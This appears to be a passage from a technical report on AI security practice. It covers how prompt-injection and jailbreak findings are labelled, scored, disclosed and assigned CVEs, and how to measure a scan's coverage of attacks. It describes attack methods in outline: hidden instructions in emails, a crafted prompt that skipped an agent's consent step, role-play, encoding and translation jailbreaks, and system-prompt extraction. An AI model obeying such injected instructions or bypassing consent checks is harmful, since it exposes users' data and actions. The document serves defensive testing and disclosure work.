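An appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE. It specifies the version of each framework, which helps when one of them changes. OWASP's larger mapping project, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), links 51 entries from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

An earlier version of this crosswalk, described in OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, also linked garak and PyRIT tests to OWASP entries. It used the 2025 list for language models, so anyone still using that version has to convert most of the numbers. For example, a scan for the old LLM07 tests for system prompt leakage, but a reader with the new list would think the result was about misinformation.

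Mappings between taxonomies help a team find related guidance, but they can't recover detail that a label never had. OWASP's Prompt Injection corresponds to both the direct and indirect forms in ATLAS, so translating the email finding from ATLAS to OWASP and back would return two candidates, one of them wrong. Mappings can also be incomplete. MITRE's own catalogue of defences, D3FEND, includes the ATLAS entries for indirect injection and data leakage but has not yet connected either to the parts of a system that a defender would protect.

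### Whether people choose the same labels

Apparently no published study has measured how often two people, or two tools, assign the same labels to the same AI finding under these schemes. Indirect evidence suggests that errors are common enough to matter.

In early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection. One of them, for the IBM i operating system, seems to be mislabeled. It describes a library call that lets a user run code with administrator rights, and it mentions no language model or prompt. A team that counted prompt injection flaws by this label would include it. MITRE's CWE staff also list overly broad entries as a common problem in CVE records.

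Labels are often missing too. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports in the AI Incident Database contain only basic information such as a title, a date and the organisation involved. The fields for type of harm and cause of failure are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently.

A team can measure its own consistency cheaply. Suppose two people independently sort 50 findings into "prompt injection" and "other", and they agree on 40. That is 80%, but if each of them chose "prompt injection" 35 times, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is then

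(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

That is moderate agreement at best. The team could use the ten disputed findings to see which definitions need work, and should settle those definitions before comparing monthly totals.

### Scoring severity

A finding's label does not indicate its severity. Invicti notes that OWASP's severity scale for Hidden Context Exposure runs from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the exposed material. For example, a leaked password that may give an attacker access to a database is more serious than a harmless instruction to be polite.

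CVSS, the usual score for software flaws, works for some AI findings, including two of the CVE records that CIRCL lists under CWE-1427. In one, a user could get a monitoring product's chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. That flaw scores 5.3 under CVSS version 4 because the attacker needs an account and the only damage is a small loss of confidentiality. The other, which scores 7.5, is in Kiro Web, Amazon's online coding tool, where crafted content could make an agent running certain models execute an attacker's commands.

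Neither score reflects how often the attack works. The closest metric in CVSS version 4, "attack requirements", covers conditions outside the attacker's control, including those that may make several attempts necessary. Its only values are none and present, so an attack that succeeds half the time can get the same score as one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. CISA's separate assessments of the two records cover known exploitation, automation and technical impact, but not success rate.

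OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds the features of agents to CVSS. Version 0.5, from 2025, calculates

score = [(CVSS base score + agent risk score) ÷ 2] × threat multiplier.

The agent risk score is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The final score is the average of the agent risk score and the CVSS score, times a multiplier of at most 1 that depends on whether working attacks exist. If the email assistant's flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5, an agent risk score of 5.5 and a multiplier of 1, its final score is 6.5. Oddly, taking the agent's features into account lowers the score in this case, because the agent risk score is below the CVSS score.

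Autonomy matters in this approach because nobody may be there to stop a bad action. The earlier OWASP crosswalk scored agent risks with and without human supervision and gave an "autonomy premium" of 1.79 points. But AIVSS rates unpredictability as a property of the agent and does not measure the success rate of a particular attack, so it does not distinguish a rare failure from a frequent one in the same assistant.

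Multiplying the severity score by the success rate would understate the risk. If instructions hidden in an email work in 12% of attempts, a score of 7.5 becomes 0.9, near the bottom of the scale. But an attacker can send more than one email, and at least one of 25 independent attempts would work about 96% of the time.

The success rate also varies with the test set-up, while the damage from a leaked document does not. A single score combining them would change whenever the test did, and a reader could not tell whether a lower score meant less damage or just a lower success rate.

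It is better to report the severity of a successful attack, the success rate with its interval, and the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. The number of attempts can matter as much as the rate. If the assistant's developer cut the rate from 12% to 2% per email, an attacker who sent 25 emails would still have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer left the rate at 12% but blocked the sender after the first suspicious message, the attacker's overall chance could stay close to 12%.

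## Reporting a finding and deciding whether it gets an identifier

Someone who finds a flaw in a software package usually tells the supplier, and a numbering authority then assigns a CVE identifier. If the flaw is in a model, the finder may have to choose whether to tell the model's developer, the company that hosts it or the maker of the product that uses it. Often none of them will assign an identifier, and security specialists disagree about whether they should.

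### The case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the fact that a model is a file of parameters, which does nothing until software loads it and gives it inputs. Before assigning a CVE to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no.

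In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to copy it. Almost any model can be copied this way if the service allows unlimited queries or returns detailed probabilities, so a CVE for one model would only describe a weakness common to nearly all of them. The practical defences, limiting queries and returning less detail, are changes to the service. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to leaked training data and to inputs that cause wrong answers. It compares these attacks to SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands in a field such as a search box. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed the commands on.

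That comparison is weaker for chatbots. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, so a chatbot that complies has arguably failed at its intended job. NVIDIA's point about usefulness is stronger. A security team that receives a CVE alert needs to know which versions are affected and what to do about them, and "this model can be jailbroken" provides neither piece of information.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for backdoors planted by poisoning the training data. A CVE may make sense there because the damaged weights are a particular file that people can identify and replace. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking the origin of the data and weights is often the better remedy.

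### The case for them

The opposing argument is based on effects. If an attacker gets private data out of a chatbot by typing a sentence, confidentiality has failed just as it would after an SQL injection, even though the model was working normally.

The same model may also be part of many products, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could spread to dozens of products and services. The owners of those products need a shared name for the flaw so that they can ask their suppliers about it and recognise when two reports describe the same problem. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks wants the CVE Program to incorporate new standards for AI vulnerabilities.

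The lack of a fix does not rule out an identifier, since software flaws can get one before anyone fixes them. At a forum in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system, according to the CVE Program's notes (2026). He was discussing the growing number of software records, but people who want identifiers for models are also asking for names.

### A loader, a prompt injection and a jailbreak

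Both sides can accept a CVE for an unsafe file loader. The PyTorch flaw CVE-2025-32434 has a range of affected versions and a fixed version, and NVIDIA attributes such flaws to the framework. Malicious files that exploit the loader are a separate problem because each is an attack, not a weakness in a product. A hub can delete such a file and a team can search for copies by checksum, but the PyTorch CVE does not help with either task.

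A prompt injection flaw in a single product can also fit the CVE format. GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, had one that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, such as a bug report. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists three affected version ranges: from 16.0 to just before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to just before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to just before 17.8.2. A package scanner can match these as easily as any other version ranges.

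GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a more intricate flaw, CVE-2026-78379, in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's package of tools for AI agents. One of the tools runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. A crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through another one, which runs tools in batches, and use a setting that skipped the consent step. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 fixes the problem.

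The upgrade presumably stops attackers from bypassing the consent step, though the model may be just as likely to follow their prompt as before. This supports NVIDIA's view that the useful record belongs to the product. But the GitLab and Amazon records share little except their weakness type, CWE-1427. If a third product were vulnerable to the same attack wording, neither record would help anyone find it.

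The CVE format fits a general jailbreak much less well. If one prompt gets eight models from five developers to give forbidden instructions, the output breaks the developers' rules but does not clearly cause the harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability that the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability requires. Counting is also a problem, because each developer would have to retrain its own models. Under the program's test of whether flaws can be fixed independently, one discovery would therefore seem to need at least five identifiers.

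Each of those CVE records would need a range of affected versions, but a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. Somebody would also have to decide whether a prompt that works in 2% of attempts counts as a vulnerability. A shared identifier would still be especially useful here, because five developers and all their customers need to know about the same prompt. An identifier for the flaw report would suit this case better than a CVE, because the report could list the models tested, the dates and the success rates without having to name a fixed version.

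### What the CVE Program has decided

The CVE Program has so far leaned towards NVIDIA's position, apparently without adopting a formal rule. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the program formed an AI working group in August 2024. The group's early view was that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only gets past a detection filter, but could qualify if it causes an ordinary security failure, such as exposing personal data.

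In January 2025 the working group was still drafting a document on the subject, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Board members agreed that a blog post should present the group's findings, partly so that the formal guidance would not surprise readers.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook mainly covers unsafe model loading and prompt injection, and is meant to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should get an identifier. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it supported adding worked examples of CVE assignments to the program's website.

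The forum in July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered, did not settle the question. It was about using AI to find bugs in ordinary software, and the organisers did not intend to announce a policy. Prompt attacks came up only briefly, in participants' written comments about new risks.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also concerns bugs that AI finds. The six-month pilot lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other suppliers' software. They must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate it. If the supplier is not a numbering authority, the company can publish a record after 72 hours unless another authority has already done so. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign CVEs.

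In *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Callahan (2026) describes Anthropic's authority to assign identifiers as covering software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. This would let Anthropic decide first whether a reported flaw in its own products gets an identifier. Software companies have long had the same power, but with much clearer criteria for using it.

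When suppliers and finders disagree about a record, the program's current policy is to present both positions in it and let users judge. At the October 2025 meeting, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision instead.

### How many AI flaws already have CVEs

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) counted the identifiers already assigned to AI flaws. Software agents sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: records unrelated to AI, ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain (such as a bug in a machine learning library), and flaws involving attacks on AI itself. One agent proposed each label and another criticised it. The agents then matched the records in the third group to attack types in NIST's taxonomy.

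About 1.57% of the records, roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Supply chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340) and attacks on AI 0.52% (about 670). Records of attacks on AI became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's attack types were still poorly represented.

These shares are so small that modest labelling errors could change them substantially. If the agents had wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in the adversarial group, those errors would account for about 630 of its 670 records. The percentages therefore make the split between the two AI groups look more certain than it is.

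The figures count only flaws that received identifiers. They seem to support the working group's view that most flaws are in the surrounding software, but if numbering authorities reject reports of flaws in models, those flaws won't appear on the CVE list, however common they are.

Definitions change the count even more. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions only two CVEs related to machine learning. The term presumably refers here to flaws in machine learning models or methods themselves, since PyTorch and other libraries have many more CVEs.

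### Coordinated disclosure and where it strains

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately so that the supplier can repair it before attackers learn the details. The supplier confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree on a publication date. On that date, they publish an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier, and users install the fix. According to CSET, these practices have developed over 40 years and have often shortened the time between discovery and repair.

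If a flaw affects several suppliers' products, or a supplier does not respond, a coordinator can take over. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*. It contacts the affected suppliers and publishes vulnerability notes.

The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) considers what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. The institute later set up an AI Security Incident Response Team, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) calls the first of its kind.

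Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team's work, told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, and that people who do report one often tell only a single vendor. They usually don't check whether other vendors, or the companies that build on their models, have the same weakness. CERT/CC can check this and, where warranted, issue CVE identifiers and notify everyone affected.

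Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Unless the finder or a coordinator contacts those competitors, they may first hear about the flaw when somebody publishes it.

Deciding when to publish a finding is also harder for models. With software, publication can wait until a fix is released. A model's developer may only be able to make an attack less likely to work, and it may never be clear when that work is finished. A long delay leaves customers unaware of the risk, but early publication gives attackers a prompt they can paste into a chat window. Finders often post jailbreaks on social media, which Longpre and colleagues link partly to confusion over which address to report to.

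Many model failures also fall outside disclosure programmes because they are not security vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and proposes a broader process, coordinated flaw disclosure. Testers tried it at the DEF CON 32 security conference in 2024. They received a model card that set out the model's purpose and the scope of the test. Their reports had to be statistically valid, so a single surprising response would not have been enough. This requirement suits failures that occur only some of the time. An independent panel settled disputes.

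### Where finders can report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The table gives their figures. A range means that some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Reporting system | Products covered | Reports accepted | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
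| Google's AI bounty programme | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Its own | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
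| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an independent incident repository | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD's framework | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 29 | No |

A hazard here is a condition that could lead to harm. The OECD has published a framework, which some governments use internally, but no public form. Most of these entries date from the second half of 2025, so a finder should check the current form.

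The reporting forms use incompatible categories. Some classify findings by flaw, others by harm or by the attacker's method, and CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC ask for no category. A finder who reports one jailbreak to three places may have to describe it in three ways, and the recipients cannot easily merge the reports.

The forms also leave out details that developers need. To investigate a failure, a developer must know which version of the model the finder used and how they accessed it. Anthropic, for example, offers several versions of Claude, with different modes, through its website, its API and other companies' products. The developer sometimes also needs the finder's location, because different laws may apply. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the finder has already made the flaw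 public, although recipients told the researchers that this was critical for setting priorities.

Several of the developers' channels are bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bounties have a long record in software security, and Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne, which runs them for many organisations, sees potential in adapting cybersecurity's methods to AI flaws. But many AI bounties exclude misuse, bias and harmful content. Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and sends content violations elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues describe Anthropic's bounty for model safety as open only to invited researchers.

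Flaw databases accept a wider range of reports and usually cover any company's products, but their operators cannot change a model. A report to AVID creates a public record that others can cite, though the finder still has to tell someone who can act on it.

### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to reduce this duplication, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and CERT/CC. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found.

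People filing reports wanted a short form, but those receiving them wanted detail. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those that suit the case. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and shows guidance on contacting the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence.

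The consultation also changed how the form records severity. Some academics pointed out that a model's tendency to flatter users may do little harm to any one person but a lot across millions of conversations. FLARE-AI therefore has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society.

The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a machine-readable format that links each item to a defined meaning. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so the finder can download the file without sharing it. The finder can also choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the file to each recipient by email or API. It can also convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and AVID use.

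Routing depends on the finder entering the right details. In a sample report in the paper, someone extracted part of several OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives detailed results only for two other models, ada and babbage. A person would notice this, but software that sorts reports by the system field would file the results under the wrong model. OpenAI makes all three models, so it would still receive the report. If the models came from different companies, a similar mistake could mean that one company doesn't receive it.

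FLARE-AI is in use, at least for sending reports to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University says that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI response team review these reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Several other organisations have committed to connecting to FLARE-AI.

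Whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs is still unknown. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring reporting rates and handling times to future work. Most of the people they consulted were in North America or Europe. FLARE-AI also does not produce the submissions that regulators require, so a company with a legal duty to report an incident must still do so separately. Easier reporting may also add to the workload of those who handle reports. CISA's vulnerability team was already handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

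### What a finder should do

Suppose a tester finds that a commercial email assistant has the flaw described earlier, in which a hidden instruction makes it send out a private document, and that the attack works in 12 of 100 attempts.

The tester should first contact the assistant's maker, which can require the user's approval before any file leaves the account. If the maker is a numbering authority, the tester can also ask it for a CVE. The request should stress that the product disclosed a private document, which is a clear loss of confidentiality, because "the model ignored its instructions" may sound like a filter bypass. If the maker is not a numbering authority or does not respond, CERT/CC is the natural next contact.

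If the bare model follows the same hidden instructions, the tester should also tell its developer. The developer's bounty may exclude the problem, so the tester should read its scope before choosing a form. Legal protection for researchers also often depends on staying within the rules of an authorised programme. If models from several developers fail in the same way, a coordinator can contact them together and try to agree on one publication date. FLARE-AI can send the report to all of those developers. The AI Incident Database is relevant if the attack harms, or nearly harms, a real user.

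A good report is short. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source maintainers, told the July 2026 forum that a report should contain the minimum needed to understand and reproduce the problem. For the email assistant, that means:

- the product and model versions, and how the tester reached them
- the email that carried the attack, the number of attempts and the number of successes
- what the assistant should have done, and what it did instead
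- whether the flaw is already public, who else has received the report, and when the tester plans to publish
- a suggested fix, if the tester has one

The full test record can go in an attachment. If the tester used a language model to help write the report, they should check every claim in it, including file and function names. Speakers at the forum described polished reports about code that did not exist. They also warned that language models tend to exaggerate severity, and said that asking a model to rate each part of a CVSS score against its definition works better than asking for a single number.

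Some material, especially real customers' data, should stay out of the report altogether. If a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, a description or short, harmless extract of the output may be enough to show that it worked, and the tester can ask the developer before sending the rest.

Until the companies have had time to respond, the public version can name the type of attack, the affected products and the effect, but unlike the private version it should leave out the working email. This tells customers enough to turn on approval for outgoing files without giving attackers the exact text. The tester should be more cautious if the same email works on other companies' products, because details published after one company has fixed its assistant could still expose the customers of the others.

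## Measuring how much of the attack space a scan covers

A tester can measure a package scanner's coverage of known flaws by installing software with 200 known CVEs and counting how many the scanner reports. If it reports 180, it has found 90%. The CVE list omits flaws nobody has discovered yet, but it gives every tester the same denominator. Models have no such list, because an attacker can send a model almost any text and researchers keep inventing new kinds of attack.

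The coverage of a model scan is the share of a stated set of attacks or weaknesses that the scan tests, and a percentage means little unless the report names the set. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) compiled one of the largest sets so far in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, using a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers. They merged 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted most of these into 507 types. One attack, GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, appeared under 29 names. The researchers added 106 of the types themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them. About 18% of newly reported attacks still extend the taxonomy, so a scan that covered the whole list today would soon be incomplete.

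### Different kinds of coverage

A scan can cover one aspect of the attack space well and another hardly at all. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, is a useful example because its developers state what they left out. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, divide single-turn jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 more specific mechanisms. They implemented at least one attack from every category, so their category coverage is 100%. But they implemented only 12 attacks and assigned each to a single mechanism, so they covered at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms, or 71%. (The published results omit one of the 12 because of a problem with the evaluator.)

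Coverage of input types and languages is a separate measure. The MLCommons benchmark uses only text, so it doesn't test how a model responds when an attacker puts the same request in a picture. A scan can also run hundreds of attack methods in English without trying any in Swahili.

Applications also have several places where an attacker can insert text, such as the chat window and the emails that the online shop's assistant reads. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) attacked 13 models through two routes to check whether a comparison of the models based on one route holds for the other.

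The last aspect is the attacker's effort, meaning the number of attempts, the length of the conversation and the computing power. CAISI's agent tests showed how much retries help an attacker, so a scan that tries each prompt once covers only attackers who don't retry.

### Building a coverage table

Iyer and colleagues arranged their attack types in a grid that can serve as a coverage table. The four rows are the attacker's possible aims: harmful output, control of the system and its tools, private information, or disruption of the service. The six columns group attacks by the defence they get around. Instructional attacks override the developer's instructions, and persuasion uses role-play or deception to get around safety training. Obfuscation hides a request from filters, while cross-modal attacks put it in an image or a sound. The last two columns cover indirect injection and attacks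 on the model's internal calculations.

To fill in the grid, a tester lists every attack method in the scan, matches each to an attack type, and finds that type's cell. Iyer and colleagues count a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark has one to four methods.

The table does this for the shop's scan plan, on the assumption that three of the four jailbreak probes use role-play, the fourth orders the model to ignore its rules, and every prompt is in English.

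| Part of the plan | Attacker's aim | Column | Attack types in that cell | Where the text enters | Effort per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 probes with hidden instructions | Control of tools | Indirect injection | 45 | Emails | 5 attempts |
| 3 role-play probes and the multi-turn attack | Harmful output | Persuasion | 108 | Chat | 5 attempts, or 3 conversations of up to 8 turns |
| 1 probe that overrides the rules | Harmful output | Instructional | 78 | Chat | 5 attempts |
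| 1 probe for the system prompt | Private information | Instructional | 10 | Chat | 5 attempts |

The plan reaches 4 of the 24 cells, or 17%. Those four cells contain 241 of the 507 attack types, so somebody could also claim 48% coverage. But if each probe uses one attack type, the plan tests only nine types, or 1.8%. Adding a Base64 copy of every jailbreak prompt would reach the obfuscation cell, which has 125 types, and raise the claimed coverage from 48% to 72%, although the scan would have gained only one encoding.

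One probe therefore cannot cover a whole category. A model that refuses requests in Base64 may still answer them in another encoding or with the letters rearranged. The email row has a further weakness, because the plan only tests whether the assistant follows hidden instructions to output a code word. This shows whether it obeys a stranger's text, but not whether it would take actions such as sending a file, which are what the row concerns.

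The team can remove cells that do not apply. If the assistant accepts no images or sound and attackers cannot reach the model's internals, the team can remove two columns, and the plan then covers 4 of 16 cells, or 25%. The remaining gaps are more informative than that percentage. For example, the plan covers no cells in the row for disrupting the service. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A shop that pays by the token would want to know whether its assistant is vulnerable to this attack.

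Testers will not always fill in the grid the same way. When two people independently classified 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86% of them. A coverage table should therefore list the probes behind each entry so that readers can check the classification.

The model itself can supply another denominator. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into tens of thousands of concepts. They then measured how strongly each benchmark activated each concept:

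coverage of a concept = its activation on the benchmark ÷ the average activation of all concepts.

A value of 1 means average coverage. Ten general benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely and overlapped substantially on others. English football was among the best-covered concepts, while keeping professional boundaries during role-play was among the worst. Role-play is a common jailbreak technique, so although these benchmarks were not attack suites, the same method might reveal gaps in a scan's coverage. The method can only find gaps in concepts the autoencoder has learned to separate.

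### Image classifiers: a standard test for a limited attack

Researchers who study image classifiers did agree on a standard attack suite, because they first limited what the attacker could do. Their usual threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge and powers, gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker may alter each value in a small colour picture by at most

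|change| ≤ 8/255,

or about 3% of the full range. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered picture the wrong label, so nobody has to judge whether a response is harmful.

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try all the changes, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of pictures still labelled correctly. This share is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack leaves it too high. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts the picture in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Its results depend on the size of each shift, which researchers had to choose. Some defences also disrupted the calculation of the direction without making the classifier much more robust.

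*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs only the classifier's outputs. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

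Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and by more than 30 for eight. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it fell from a reported 64% to 0%, and for a classifier of small colour images, it fell from 67% to 27%. By contrast, the robust accuracy of a widely used 2018 defence, which trains the classifier on attacked images, fell only from 47% to 44%.

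The individual results also show that testing one attack reveals little about the rest of its category. One classifier still labelled 89% of pictures correctly under the first version of PGD, but none under the second, which had the same limit on changes and maximised a different measure of error.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard that soon had more than 120 evaluations. It fixed the permitted changes to inputs for each dataset and excluded classifiers that AutoAttack could not test reliably, such as those with random components. It also accepted results from other attacks and listed the lowest robust accuracy found for each classifier.

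Those outside results matter because even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Against one classifier, its random search did much better than its attacks with full knowledge of the model, which suggested to its developers that something was blocking those attacks. The classifier's original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Restarting the random search 30 times instead of once lowered the measured accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when it detects this pattern.

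RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But its success depended on a narrow threat model, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal. For language models, researchers have no agreed limit separating permitted prompts from forbidden ones, and they usually need a fallible evaluator to decide whether an attack worked.

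### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo

The best-known benchmarks for language models fix a list of harmful goals instead. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful requests for *HarmBench*, including 110 that come with an image. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and no attack or defence worked well in every case. They fixed response length at 512 tokens because changing it could alter the success rate by up to 30% under older evaluators. HarmBench covers many kinds of harmful output but does not test whether an agent can be made to misuse its tools.

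*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, which helps to detect models that refuse everything. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. JailbreakBench also publishes the attack prompts and responses, so other researchers can repeat a test with the same prompts.

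*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection against agents that use tools, in four simulated environments for office work, Slack messages, travel booking and banking. Each test combines an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal hidden in material the agent will read. A program then checks the outcome, such as whether money has reached the attacker's account. This avoids using a language model as the evaluator, which the injected text might also fool.

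The first version of AgentDojo had 629 security tests across four environments, but that number overstates its breadth because the tests were combinations of 97 tasks and only 27 attacker goals. In the office environment, for example, 40 tasks and 6 attacker goals made 240 tests. By June 2026, AgentDojo had more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

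Some AgentDojo tests also have a design fault. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the injected text replaces the contents of the bill the agent is supposed to pay. The agent then cannot complete the task even if it resists the attack, so its score for useful work under attack is too low.

Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent on their grid. HarmBench covered four cells in the row for harmful output, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo covered the same two cells for indirect injection. Together, the three benchmarks covered at most 6 of 24 cells, and adding JailbreakBench and two others did not increase that number. None of the six benchmarks covered disruption of the service or attacks on a model's internals.

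The same three benchmarks cover about 80% of the attack types if a benchmark gets credit for every type in a cell it reaches. HarmBench, for example, gets credit for all 364 types in its four cells, though it has only 18 attack methods. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, partly because researchers have written most about the cells the benchmarks cover. Neither figure measures how well the benchmarks cover the attacks a particular application will face.

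### Gaps in newer systems and other languages

More agent benchmarks have appeared since AgentDojo, but most still use fixed tasks and ready-made attack templates. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this can create a "false sense of security", because a defence can score well by refusing broadly. Such a defence might still fail when the agent has to read a tool's output to decide what to do next, but the benchmarks rarely include tasks of this kind. *MobileJailBench* (2026) extends testing to agents that operate a phone, with 520 tasks in more than 20 widely used apps.

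Coverage is patchy for images and worse for audio. HarmBench includes images, but JailbreakBench and AgentDojo use only text, and none of the three tests audio. Iyer and colleagues included an attack type that hides instructions in audio, but none of the 932 papers they examined mentioned it.

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that translating a harmful request into a less common language can get it past a model's safety training. Even so, most testing is in English. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks, mostly of general ability, and found that 44 were only in English. A team whose customers write in other languages will probably have to write or translate some of its own attacks and find evaluators who can read the responses.

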